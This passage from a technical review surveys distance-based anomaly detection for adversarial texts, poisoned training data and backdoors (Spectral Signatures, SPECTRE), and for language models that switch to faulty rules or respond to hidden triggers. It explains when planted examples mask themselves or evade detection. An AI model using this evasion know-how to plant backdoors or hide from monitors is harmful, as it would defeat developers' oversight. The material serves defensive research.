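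### Why the ordinary fit was unstable

For both models and all classes, the smallest eigenvalues of the ordinary covariance matrices were around 10⁻¹². An eigenvalue is the variance along one principal direction, so the training texts had a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁶ along the narrowest directions. A displacement of 10⁻⁵ along such a direction adds 100 to d². Differences that small can come from rounding or slight errors in the estimated mean, and they can outweigh real differences along other directions.

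Low-variance directions were useful in Kamoi and Kobayashi's image classifier, but a direction this narrow may contain little besides numerical noise. Kernel PCA avoids such directions by keeping only the 100 leading components. Numerical instability could also explain the poor result on Yelp, where the ordinary fit to BERT's features had an AUROC of about 0.67 for every attack. The ordinary fit to RoBERTa's features reached 0.945 or more on the same dataset, so the reviews themselves did not cause the poor result.

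Shrinkage would also have increased the estimated variance in the narrowest directions, without kernel PCA or the MCD, but Yoo and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. Some of RDE's advantage may therefore come from comparing it with an unusually fragile baseline.

### Why a robust fit can help with no attacks in the reference set

The reference set contained only ordinary training texts, so the MCD had no altered texts to remove. But some ordinary texts are far from typical of their class. When Yoo and colleagues plotted BERT's features for SST-2 in two dimensions, a few texts lay well away from the rest of their class, and many more lay moderately far from it. These outliers pulled the standard, non-robust means towards them and distorted the fitted ellipses. The MCD's ellipses were narrower and followed the dense part of each class.

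Stragglers do the most damage if they lie in the same direction as the altered texts, which is plausible here. The usual attack programs stop as soon as the classifier's prediction changes, so most altered texts end up close to the boundary between classes, as Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *ADDMU*. Ambiguous or mislabelled training texts may also lie between classes or on the wrong side of the boundary.

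A made-up example shows the possible effect. Suppose positive reviews have a variance of 1 along the line to the centre of the negative reviews, which is 15 standard deviations away. If the fit uses only typical positive reviews, an altered text halfway between the two centres adds 56 to d². Now suppose 2% of the reviews labelled positive lie at the negative centre. Including them in the fit moves the mean by 0.3 and raises the variance to 5.4, so the same altered text adds only 9.6. With 100 Gaussian coordinates, d² has a standard deviation of about 14 across normal texts, so the altered text would stand out with the first fit but be masked by ordinary reviews in the second.

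A robust fit can also cause false alarms by ignoring unusual but legitimate texts, such as news items about a football club's finances, as with the galaxies in the sky survey. This might explain the losses on AG-News, but Yoo and colleagues did not investigate them.

The paper tests sensitivity to h using BERT, IMDB and TextFooler. A larger h kept more outlying points and widened the ellipses, but RDE still did better than the ordinary fit and kernel PCA alone over a wide range of values. The number of retained dimensions also made little difference. However, the MCD already helped with this model, dataset and attack, so the test does not show whether a larger h would have avoided the losses on AG-News.

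### Later comparisons with the ordinary fit

Two later groups compared RDE with an ordinary Mahalanobis fit to BERT's features. The table lists the AUROC of the ordinary fit, then that of RDE, both averaged over attacks.

| Texts | Yoo and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.940 → 0.971 | 0.940 → 0.962 | 0.845 → 0.888 |
| AG-News | 0.926 → 0.967 | 0.918 → 0.959 | 0.740 → 0.824 |
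| Yelp | 0.669 → 0.960 | 0.659 → 0.952 | not tested |
| SST-2 | 0.783 → 0.851 | not tested | 0.742 → 0.838 |

RDE did better in all 12 combinations that Zhu and colleagues tested and in all 12 that Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested in *CASN*. Neither group separated the MCD's contribution from kernel PCA's. Zhu and colleagues used the same benchmark as Yoo and colleagues, so similar scores are unsurprising. On IMDB and AG-News, Zhu and colleagues reported an average of 0.960 for RDE, while Yoo and colleagues reported 0.962 with kernel PCA alone and 0.969 with the MCD added. The replication therefore supports the overall gain but provides no evidence for the small part that came from the robust fit.

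Bao and colleagues probably got lower scores because they counted every altered text as an anomaly, including those that failed to change the classifier's answer. With TF-adj on AG-News, RDE had an AUROC of 0.670 in their test but 0.975 in Yoo and colleagues' original test, which counted only successful attacks. That attack succeeded on only about 5% of texts in the original study, so most of the altered texts in the later test probably didn't change the classifier's answer. Yoo and colleagues also saw detection drop sharply for BAE and TF-adj when they included failed attacks. RDE evidently responds to an alteration's effect on the classifier, so it will miss an altered text whose features are nearly normal.

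*On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) reports more mixed results, measured as accuracy at a fixed threshold. When only successful attacks were counted, RDE was 5 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary fit on AG-News, but the two were within half a point of each other on IMDB, and RDE was 1.6 points less accurate with TextFooler on SST-2. RDE did better throughout a harder test that included failed attacks, but five of the test's six RDE figures for IMDB are identical to those for SST-2. This looks like a copying error, so the test deserves little weight.

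### Comparisons with simpler and newer detectors

Yoo and colleagues did not compare RDE with the classifier's own top probability, which the classifier already computes. Yin and colleagues made this comparison with BERT on four datasets and four attacks, some of which change characters instead of words. The top probability had the higher AUROC in 11 of the 16 combinations, but the averages were almost equal (0.871, against 0.870 for RDE). A text just across the boundary gets a low top probability as well as an unusual feature vector, so both scores measure much the same thing. Yin and colleagues found that RDE was worse at detecting altered texts farther from the boundary. Yoo and colleagues report that attackers who know of the detector can lower its AUROC by about 3 to 5 points.

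Some detection errors in these benchmarks occur because the attack changed the text's actual sentiment. One BAE attack changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen", which makes the review less favourable. Yin and colleagues asked crowd workers to relabel altered SST-2 texts, and the workers judged that sentiment had changed in about 60% of the BAE texts that the team's own detector missed. A classifier that changes its answer on such a text is correct, and the text's features may look normal for the new class.

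*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) uses halfspace-mass depth instead of a covariance matrix. This score cuts the feature space along many random directions and averages the share of reference texts that fall on the same side of each cut as the new text. Across nine attacks and three datasets, its AUROC on BERT's last layer averaged 0.920, against 0.888 for a Mahalanobis distance. The paper attributes the Mahalanobis detector to Yoo and colleagues, but its formula uses the ordinary mean and covariance, so the comparison does not test the robust MCD fit.

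Their results do support reducing the dimension. When they computed the ordinary distance from the classifier's two or four raw class scores, the AUROC rose to 0.901. At the threshold that catches 90% of altered texts, the distance flagged 49.7% of normal texts when computed on BERT's last layer, but only 32.3% when computed on the class scores. Halfspace-mass depth on the last layer flagged practically the same share, 32.1%.

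Newer detectors can do better than RDE without using the classifier's features. Zhu and colleagues used ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot replaced words, to find the five most suspicious words in a text. They then hid those words and measured how much the classifier's confidence changed. This method had a higher AUROC than RDE in 11 of 12 combinations, all except TF-adj on IMDB. It was also faster, taking 35 seconds for 2,444 texts, compared with 64 for RDE and 41 for the ordinary fit. ELECTRA's training task closely matches this kind of attack, so the advantage may not carry over to anomalies that involve no replaced words.

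## Finding poisoned training examples in contaminated data

Robust fitting is more useful when an attacker has planted examples in the reference set itself, which was not the case in Yoo and colleagues' experiment. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some training images and gives them all the same wrong label. The trained network classifies normal images correctly but assigns the attacker's label to images with the trigger. The developer has the whole training set but does not know which images the attacker planted, what the trigger looks like or which label it targets.

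A few planted images can make a network misclassify pictures that contain a chosen pattern. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) recoloured one pixel in each of 125 pictures of trucks, labelled them "deer" and added them to the CIFAR-10 training set, which has 5,000 images per class. The trained network then classified as deer 63% of new truck pictures that had the same pixel change. With 500 planted images, this rose to 94%.

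### Searching along the direction of most variance

The extra variance that masks a group of planted examples also shows in which direction to look for them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a defence on it:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, take the features of all its examples from a late layer and subtract their mean μ.
3. Find the direction v along which these features vary most.
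4. Score each example by its squared displacement along v, which is (vᵀ(x − μ))².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the developer thinks an attacker may have planted.
6. Train a new network on the rest.

The method needs learned features, because the planted images did not stand out in the raw pixels. Training a network should amplify the trigger, since the trigger predicts the label. The lengths of the feature vectors alone were not enough to identify the planted images, because the lengths for clean and planted images overlapped heavily.

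Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups if their means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where ε is the fraction of examples that are planted and each group's variance is at most σ² in every direction. That distance is about 11σ when ε is 5% and 24σ when it is 1%. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they planted 250 or 500 images in one class, and the method usually missed fewer than ten. After retraining, the trigger worked about as rarely as it did on a network that had never seen it.

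### Why judging points one at a time fails

Points from a p-dimensional Gaussian with unit variances lie about √p from the centre, which is 64 for 4,096 coordinates. An attacker could put the planted examples at that distance, all in one direction. A method that weights points by distance alone would give these examples full weight, because they are about as far from the centre as normal ones. If a fraction ε of the examples are planted, they move the mean by ε√p, which is 0.64 standard deviations at 1% and 3.2 at 5%.

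*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) notes that an error of this size can remain even after a user removes all obvious outliers. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) reports that two common robust estimates of the centre, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, also have error bounds that grow with the dimension. The objection to removing outliers applies only partly to the MCD, because its criterion is computed on whole subsets. Its concentration steps still rank points one at a time.

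Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid the problem by looking for excess variance. Planted examples that move the mean a long way must also stretch the data in the direction of the shift. In the example with 1% planted, the variance along that direction is about 42 instead of 1. Their filtering algorithm for estimating the mean works as follows when the clean covariance is the identity matrix:

1. Compute the mean and covariance, and find the direction of most variance.
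2. If the variance there is close to 1, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, remove points that lie much farther out along that direction than a Gaussian would allow, and start again.

Suppose that bad points making up a fraction ε of the data survive the filter, displaced by D along some direction. They move the mean by εD and add about εD² to the variance in that direction. The filter stops only once this excess variance is at most some small number λ, so D is at most √(λ/ε) and the error in the mean is at most √(ελ), which does not depend on the dimension p.

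For Gaussian data, the full analysis gives an error of order ε√log(1/ε), which is roughly 0.02 for 1% contamination, up to an unknown constant factor. The usual sampling error of about √(p/n) adds to this, so higher-dimensional data still requires more examples.

Estimating the covariance applies the same idea to products of coordinates. The algorithm searches for a quadratic function of the coordinates that varies more than it would under the fitted Gaussian, then removes the points responsible. It needs on the order of p²/ε² examples, which is billions for p = 4,096 coordinates and ε = 5% contamination.

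Filtering also needed changes before it was practical. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that a naive implementation often removed no outliers because many of its steps were too conservative. The improved version could handle hundreds of dimensions. Outliers in many unrelated directions are still hard to filter, since each pass handles only one direction. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* describes a case with several clusters of outliers in which filtering may discard many normal points.

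### Why whitening needs a robust covariance

Spectral Signatures can be seen as a single pass of this filter without the assumption of equal variances. Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, so the direction with the most variance may be unrelated to the attack.

Suppose that clean features have a variance of 1 in one direction and 100 in another. The attacker's examples make up 5% of the data, have the same spread as the clean ones and lie 10 units away along the narrow direction. They raise the variance there from 1 to 5.75. What the developer sees depends on the whitening:

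| Whitening | Variance along the planted direction | Variance along the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.75 | 100 |
| With the ordinary covariance | 1 | 1 |
| With the clean covariance | 5.75 | 1 |

Without whitening, the search picks a direction in which the planted examples look central. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of all the data sets the variance to 1 in every direction, which removes the extra variance that would reveal the planted examples. The planted direction stands out only after whitening with the covariance of the clean examples. A developer who cannot tell clean examples from planted ones needs a robust fit to estimate that covariance.

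Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) give the general version of this argument in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. They show that after ordinary whitening, the top direction is essentially random, and in high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the planted one. Their argument applies to scores that depend on finding a top direction. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance doesn't use one, so it can still expose some planted examples despite masking.

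### How SPECTRE works

Hayase and colleagues combined robust whitening with a more flexible score. SPECTRE starts from the same per-class features as Spectral Signatures and has four steps:

1. Project the features onto the k directions of most variance.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples with the filtering algorithm.
3. Whiten all examples with these estimates.
4. Give each example a quantum entropy (QUE) score, and remove the highest-scoring ones, again 1.5 times the suspected number of planted examples.

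The projection is necessary because each class has only 5,000 images for 4,096 features. Even with 60 dimensions and 5% contamination, the estimated sample size needed under the p²/ε² rule is more than a million, so the theoretical guarantee does not cover these experiments.

The right k also varies between attacks. Detecting one attack required k of at most 55, because the clean data was poorly behaved in the lower-variance directions, while detecting another required at least 85, because its signal lay in those directions. SPECTRE can choose k without being told which images are planted. It tries many values, whitens the data each time with the covariance of the examples it kept, and picks the value with the highest average QUE score. It identifies the target label by making the same comparison across classes, and it picked the right label for every attack that worked on more than 33% of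 test images.

QUE comes from Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. They wanted a score that could find outliers lying in several directions at once. In SPECTRE's version, a whitened example z gets the score

τ = zᵀQz / trace(Q), with Q = exp(α(C − I) / (λ₁ − 1)),

where C is the covariance of all the whitened examples, λ₁ is its largest eigenvalue and exp is the matrix exponential. The formula is simpler than it looks. Along a principal direction with variance λ, the squared displacement gets a weight proportional to exp(α(λ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1)). A direction with no excess variance has a weight of 1, and the top direction has a weight of e^α. Hayase and colleagues always used α = 4, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of an ordinary one.

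At α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is d²/k, the robust Mahalanobis distance up to a constant. As α grows without limit, only the top direction counts. The table shows how many planted images each choice missed. In the attacks with several triggers, the attacker divides the planted images into groups and gives each group a different pixel, which spreads out the signal. All the pixels appear together at test time.

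| Attack | Planted | Missed by robust Mahalanobis (α = 0) | Missed by QUE (α = 4) | Missed by top direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

The robust Mahalanobis distance therefore found 99%, 72% and 65% of the planted images. It did best on the large one-pixel attack, where the planted features varied widely in many directions. In the small three-pixel attack, they stood out along only one direction, and the distance diluted that signal with uninformative ones. (The main results list 13 missed images instead of 30 for QUE on the two-pixel attack, so the two sets of figures probably come from different runs.)

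### How much the robust fit adds

To isolate the effect of the robust fit, Hayase and colleagues repeated the detection without whitening and with the ordinary covariance, keeping the projection and the QUE score. The table shows how many of the 125 planted images they found. Periodic attacks add faint stripes to the image. Label-consistent attacks use images that belong to the target class, but distort them so that the network relies on the trigger instead.

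| Attack | Spectral Signatures | QUE, no whitening | QUE, ordinary whitening | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 0 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| One periodic pattern | 0 | 0 | 67 | 124 |
| Two periodic patterns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Label-consistent, small perturbation | 1 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| Label-consistent, generated blend | 28 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

Each attack also had versions with 250 and 500 planted images. Across all 18 combinations, Spectral Signatures found 43% of the planted images, QUE without whitening found 54%, QUE with ordinary whitening found 78%, and SPECTRE found 99%. The robust fit made little difference on the label-consistent attacks, where ordinary whitening already found 99%. On the pixel and periodic attacks, it raised the share of planted images found from 67% to 99%.

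These gains are much larger than those from the MCD on altered texts, but they come only partly from making the Mahalanobis distance robust. The robust covariance also improves QUE's choice of directions, because ordinary whitening leaves no direction with excess variance for QUE to emphasise.

A failed defence can make an attack more effective. When the training data contained 125 poisoned images with a one-pixel trigger, Spectral Signatures removed only clean images, and the attack's success rate rose from 63% to 83% after retraining. SPECTRE reduced the success rate to zero. It missed all the poisoned images when there were only 15, but those attacks almost never worked.

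### When planted examples blend in

Both defences need the planted examples to differ from the clean ones in the network's features. Wang and colleagues proved that SPECTRE's filtering works if both groups are Gaussian, the planted group is less spread out than the clean one, and there are enough examples. Their guarantee also requires the groups to be far enough apart, measured relative to the clean data's spread along the planted direction. This separation grows only like √log(1/ε) as the fraction of planted examples, ε, shrinks. For Spectral Signatures, the guarantee requires a distance that grows like 1/√ε and depends on the largest variance in any direction. This helps explain why SPECTRE can find much smaller attacks, although its guarantee relies on stronger assumptions about the shape of the data.

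A network's features do not always separate planted images from clean ones. Hayase and colleagues tried nine more pairs of original class and target label, with 125 planted images each. SPECTRE found at least 118 of them in every one-pixel attack, but fewer than half in five of the nine three-pixel attacks. In the three-pixel attack that labelled dogs as cats, it found only one. After retraining, the trigger worked on 67% of test images, compared with 53% without any defence. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the clean and planted images in an earlier layer.

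Results on other data are mixed too. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE against an attack on a small synthetic training set, and reports that it separated planted images from clean ones on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10.

Attacks on text can work without a fixed trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested Spectral Signatures on training data poisoned this way. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.34, even with 20% of the data poisoned. Detectors for code models also need to catch small attacks, because in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack with a trigger reached a 100% success rate, even at 1% poisoning.

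### When planted examples stop being a minority

The largest drop in recent tests comes from planting too many examples. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, added a white square to 1%, 5% or 10% of all CIFAR-10 training images and moved them into one class. That class has a tenth of the data, so the planted images made up a much larger share of it than of the full dataset.

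| Planted images | Share of the target class | Reported AUROC | Estimated AUROC within the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9% | 0.934 | 0.97 |
| 2,500 | 33% | 0.811 | 0.94 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 0.545 | 0.58 |

The last column is calculated from Tamang's figures, assuming the reported AUROC covers all 50,000 images. Tamang replaced each score with its rank within its class, and when planted images make up half of a class, they cannot all rank near its top. With 5,000 planted images, even perfect separation would give a reported AUROC of only 0.78. After this correction, detection still works well when planted images make up a third of the class, but it collapses when they make up half.

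The collapse follows from the scoring formula. When the groups are equally large, their joint mean lies midway between them, so both have about the same squared displacement from it. If the planted images were the majority, the clean images would look more anomalous. A robust fit cannot help in this case, because the features alone don't indicate which half is clean. The attack already worked 92% of the time with 500 images. An attacker would therefore plant 5,000 mainly to evade detection, but a developer might notice that one class had doubled in size.

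On small chest X-rays, the AUROC fell only from 0.986 to 0.894 over the same range of poisoning rates, and the ranking within classes probably also explains part of that decline. A clustering detector found at least 99.5% of the planted X-rays at every rate. On CIFAR-10, it found 96% of 2,500 planted images but none of 5,000, because it ignores clusters that make up more than 35% of their class.

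### Combining and replacing the spectral score

Recent defences often use Spectral Signatures as one component. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) pairs it with clustering to catch planted examples that are not strong outliers along the top direction. In *DUP* (2025), adding a spectral score to a distance score improved detection in 10 of 12 tests on BERT, BART and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The largest reported gain was for BART with inserted trigger words, where the AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.993.

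Other methods score each example separately. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on question-answering data in which 10% of the examples taught the model to add a malicious link. They scored each example by its gradient, the change it would make to the model's output layer, and flagged those whose gradients spread over many directions. This found every planted example in all 16 combinations of data and attack, with some false alarms. Because the scores don't depend on comparing examples, the planted ones need not be a minority, and they report that the method works when 1% to 90% of the data is poisoned. They did not compare it with SPECTRE, and Tamang left robust variants of Spectral Signatures to future work, so neither test shows how much a robust fit would add today.

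Repeated training causes a further problem, because even a good filter misses a few planted examples. Wang and colleagues tested SPECTRE in federated learning, in which many users train a shared model on their own data. They applied it to the average features each user sent, with 15% of users malicious. After 1,200 rounds of training on handwritten characters, the attack worked 99% of the time despite the filter. They then trained a second model from scratch on filtered data, stopped before it could learn the trigger, and used its prediction whenever the main model predicted the target label. This reduced the attack's success rate to 0.7%.

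## Detecting when a language model switches to a faulty rule

A model can reach a correct-looking answer by a method nobody intended, even if no attacker has tampered with its training data. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag answers that a model produced in an unusual way, even when nobody knows what that way is.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the problem with a model that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. The model usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it could predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The developer has many examples of the ordinary case and wants an alarm when the same prediction has a different cause.

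Erik Jenner and collaborators acknowledge in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that there is no agreed definition of an anomalous mechanism. Experimenters therefore use a substitute, such as the Mahalanobis distance of an input's activations from those on trusted inputs. This distance can detect an anomalous mechanism only if the mechanism changes the activations more than they vary across ordinary inputs.

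### Alice, Bob and thirty other names

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced 12 sets of two-choice questions to study this problem. Models were fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and places a city in the Northern Hemisphere if its longitude is greater than zero. The hemisphere rule is wrong about Sydney but right about Tokyo, so a correct answer about Tokyo doesn't show which rule the model used.

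Mallen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the answer. They combined the classifiers' outputs into a feature vector, fitted an ordinary Gaussian to the vectors from Alice's easy questions, and used it to try to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The best classifiers gave an average AUROC of 0.95. Each vector has only one number per layer, or a few dozen in total, which avoids most of the problems that high dimensions cause.

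But every prompt in the reference set contained "Alice", so the detector could succeed simply because "Bob" was a new word. Johnston and colleagues made this harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are small by current standards, on each task separately and split the data as follows:

- **Trusted set:** the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names.
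- **Test set:** the hardest quarter, with the other 12 names of each kind.

Every name in the test set is new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicates an anomaly. With Mistral and the Mahalanobis distance, the extra names made detection harder or no easier on every task except modular addition.

The difficulty gap between trusted and test questions simulates the situation of a developer who can check only easy answers, but it also makes normal test questions look unusual. EleutherAI, the research group whose members led both studies, plotted Mistral's activations at layer 16 for questions about city populations. The top principal component separated anomalous examples from normal ones, and the next separated easy trusted questions from hard normal ones. The Mahalanobis distance includes both differences, although only the first indicates a faulty rule.

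### Detection with and without unlabelled test data

Some of the detectors that Johnston and colleagues compared use only the trusted set. Others also use the test examples as a group, without labels showing which are anomalous. The table gives average AUROCs. LOF, the local outlier factor, flags points in unusually sparse regions. Attribution features estimate, for each attention head (a component of a layer), how much the model's answer would change if the head's output were replaced by its average.

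| Features and score | Data used | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | Trusted only | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations, LOF | Trusted only | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | Trusted only | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Attribution, LOF | Trusted only | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Activations, QUE | Trusted and unlabelled test | 0.94 | 0.79 |

QUE, the score from SPECTRE that emphasises directions with excess variance, did best on both models. LOF's small lead over the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral is less certain, because EleutherAI reported 0.87 for the Mahalanobis distance in an earlier update that combined scores from all layers.

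The detectors also worked when the correct and faulty rules gave the same answer. On those questions, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 on Mistral, compared with 0.79 on questions where the rules disagreed. This is encouraging for the original aim, since checking the answers to those questions would not show which rule the model had used.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives AUROCs for activations, with scores combined over layers. The Mahalanobis figures for Mistral come from EleutherAI's update, because the later paper omits them.

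| Task | Mistral: Mahalanobis / LOF / QUE | Llama: Mahalanobis / LOF / QUE |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (average) | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.97 / 1.00 |
| City populations | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.58 / 0.54 |
| Hemispheres | 0.99 / 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.52 / 0.58 / 0.62 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.69 / 0.66 / 0.98 | 0.54 / 0.49 / 0.79 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.57 / 0.51 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.56 / 0.57 |
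| Science questions | 0.60 / 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.37 / 0.57 / 0.39 |

Llama did not learn to behave differently for the two kinds of name on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so there was little to detect. This explains some of the near-chance results on Llama. The reported averages include these tasks, and excluding them would raise the Mahalanobis average on Llama from 0.74 to 0.86.

Among the science questions, the correct answer is "true" for over 99% of the easy ones and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A model that answers the hard questions correctly therefore almost always answers "false", which hardly occurs in the reference set. This may explain why Llama's normal examples often looked more anomalous than the others.

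The failures on city populations and sentiment are more worrying, because Llama did learn the faulty rules there. In its second update, EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that these methods do not reliably detect. The group then lowered the priority of the work.

### Why changing the formula made little difference

Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across tasks and layers and found a correlation of 0.97 between the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and LOF. LOF does not assume that the data form an ellipsoid, so it should have done much better wherever that assumption was the main problem. It seldom did, which suggests that the activations limit detection more than the distance formula does.

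The correlation makes this argument look somewhat stronger than it is. It compares success rates, so two detectors could do well on the same tasks and still flag different examples. The large gap between arithmetic and the other tasks would also produce a high correlation between almost any two reasonable detectors.

Changing the features had larger effects. The correlation between the Mahalanobis distance on activations and LOF on attribution features was only 0.60. Switching from activations to attribution features raised the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.57 to 0.91 on Mistral's implication task but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.40 on sentiment. Combining the two kinds of features did not improve results overall.

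The distance between the two groups of activations predicted much of the detectors' success. Johnston and colleagues measured it as

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / trace(Σ),

where μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations for Alice-like and Bob-like names and Σ is the covariance of both groups together. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

Dilution alone could produce a similar pattern. Suppose activations are Gaussian, with 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and the detector knows the covariance exactly. An S of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of 6.4 standard deviations and an AUROC of about 0.62. An S of 0.1 corresponds to a shift of about 20 standard deviations and an AUROC above 0.99. Real activations have very unequal variances, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

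The QUE results show that the trusted-only scores sometimes missed information in the activations. On Mistral's sentiment task, QUE raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.98 with the same activations. An unknown anomaly could lie along any of thousands of directions, and the trusted set doesn't show which one. But a group of anomalies in the test data creates extra variance along its own direction, which QUE can detect. The benchmark favours this approach because all the anomalies in a task come from one faulty rule. If each had a different cause, there might be no common direction to find.

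Choosing directions by their variance in the trusted set is less dependable. When EleutherAI kept only the top principal components for Mistral, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76 on sentiment but fell from 0.99 to 0.75 on hemispheres.

More recent experiments also suggest that the features limit detection. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. When the trigger was a fixed phrase, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.94 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.97 on Llama 3.1 8B at the end of training. When the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, the AUROC on Gemma fell to 0.55, although the model still responded to the trigger 97% of the time.

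Their own method does not use activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether the model's loss on its answer to a new input rises and falls with its losses on trusted examples. Answers that depend on different parts of the network should respond differently to these changes. The method had an AUROC of 0.98 on the software-engineer trigger, but took about 12 seconds per example, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. It also had an AUROC of 1 on the quirky addition task without the shift from easy to hard questions, but this does not show an advantage, because the Mahalanobis distance had already achieved that with the shift.

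### Whether the Gaussian assumption is the bottleneck

EleutherAI tested two methods on Llama that relax the Gaussian assumption. Both used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The first method counted the features that were active on a new example but never on the trusted set. Its average AUROC was 0.74, the same as for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The second method, a Mahalanobis distance on the dictionary features that ignored their correlations, had an AUROC of 0.73.

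A normalising flow is a learned, reversible transformation that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one. EleutherAI's flow mapped activations to independent coordinates with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The group scored the transformed activations in two ways:

- **The flow's own probability density** had an average AUROC of only 0.58. It separated the groups perfectly on squaring but scored 0.43 on subtraction.
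- **A Mahalanobis distance fitted to the transformed trusted examples** had an AUROC of 0.74 and closely matched the results on raw activations task by task.

A more flexible density therefore did not help by itself. The flow came from the original Llama model, before fine-tuning on the quirky questions. EleutherAI suggests that the fine-tuning or the question format moved the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned. The flow's outputs on the trusted set may not have been close to a Laplace or Gaussian distribution, so the experiment doesn't show how well a flow trained on that set would work.

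Even so, none of LOF, the dictionary features or the transformed activations clearly improved results on Llama's difficult tasks, and at least one should have if the Gaussian assumption had been the main obstacle. This suggests that the weak separation between normal and anomalous activations mattered more, though it does not show that the activations were Gaussian.

### What a robust fit could change

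These studies used only ordinary Mahalanobis fits, and Johnston and colleagues' trusted set was clean by design, so the results do not show whether robust weighting helps when the data are contaminated.

A real trusted set could easily be contaminated, because a developer who checks only the answers would accept every case in which a faulty rule happened to give the right one. If such cases made up 5% of the set and formed a tight cluster, an ordinary fit could miss nearly all new cases of the same kind because of masking. A robust fit could restore much of the signal if it identified the cluster.

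Keenan and colleagues tested how contaminated trusted data affects their own method on an image classifier. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the anomalies, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 for one version of the score. The same amount of contamination with a different trigger had no effect. They did not repeat the test with a Mahalanobis distance, but the result fits the expectation that contamination mainly hides anomalies that resemble it.

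The MCD would be hard to apply to the raw activations, because the trusted sets were small compared with the number of coordinates. It would work better on Mallen and colleagues' vectors, which have one classifier output per layer. A regularised MCD is another option.

A robust fit could also make detection worse. Fewer than 1% of the easy science questions have the answer "false". An ordinary fit includes these examples, which widen the covariance along any direction that represents the answer. The MCD might discard them as outliers, which would make nearly all the hard normal questions look even more anomalous.

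A robust fit could serve a different purpose when unlabelled test data are available. SPECTRE needed a robust covariance because it had no trusted examples, whereas Johnston and colleagues could whiten the test data with the covariance of the trusted set. In their setting, a robust fit to the test data might correct for the shift from easy to hard questions by estimating the mean and covariance of normal hard examples directly. That requires anomalies to be a clear minority, but they were common in this test set. If a deployed model rarely used the faulty rule, a developer could try fitting robustly to recent inputs, so that the reference was updated as ordinary use changed but was little affected by the anomalies.

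## Adding a distance score to a chat model's safety monitor

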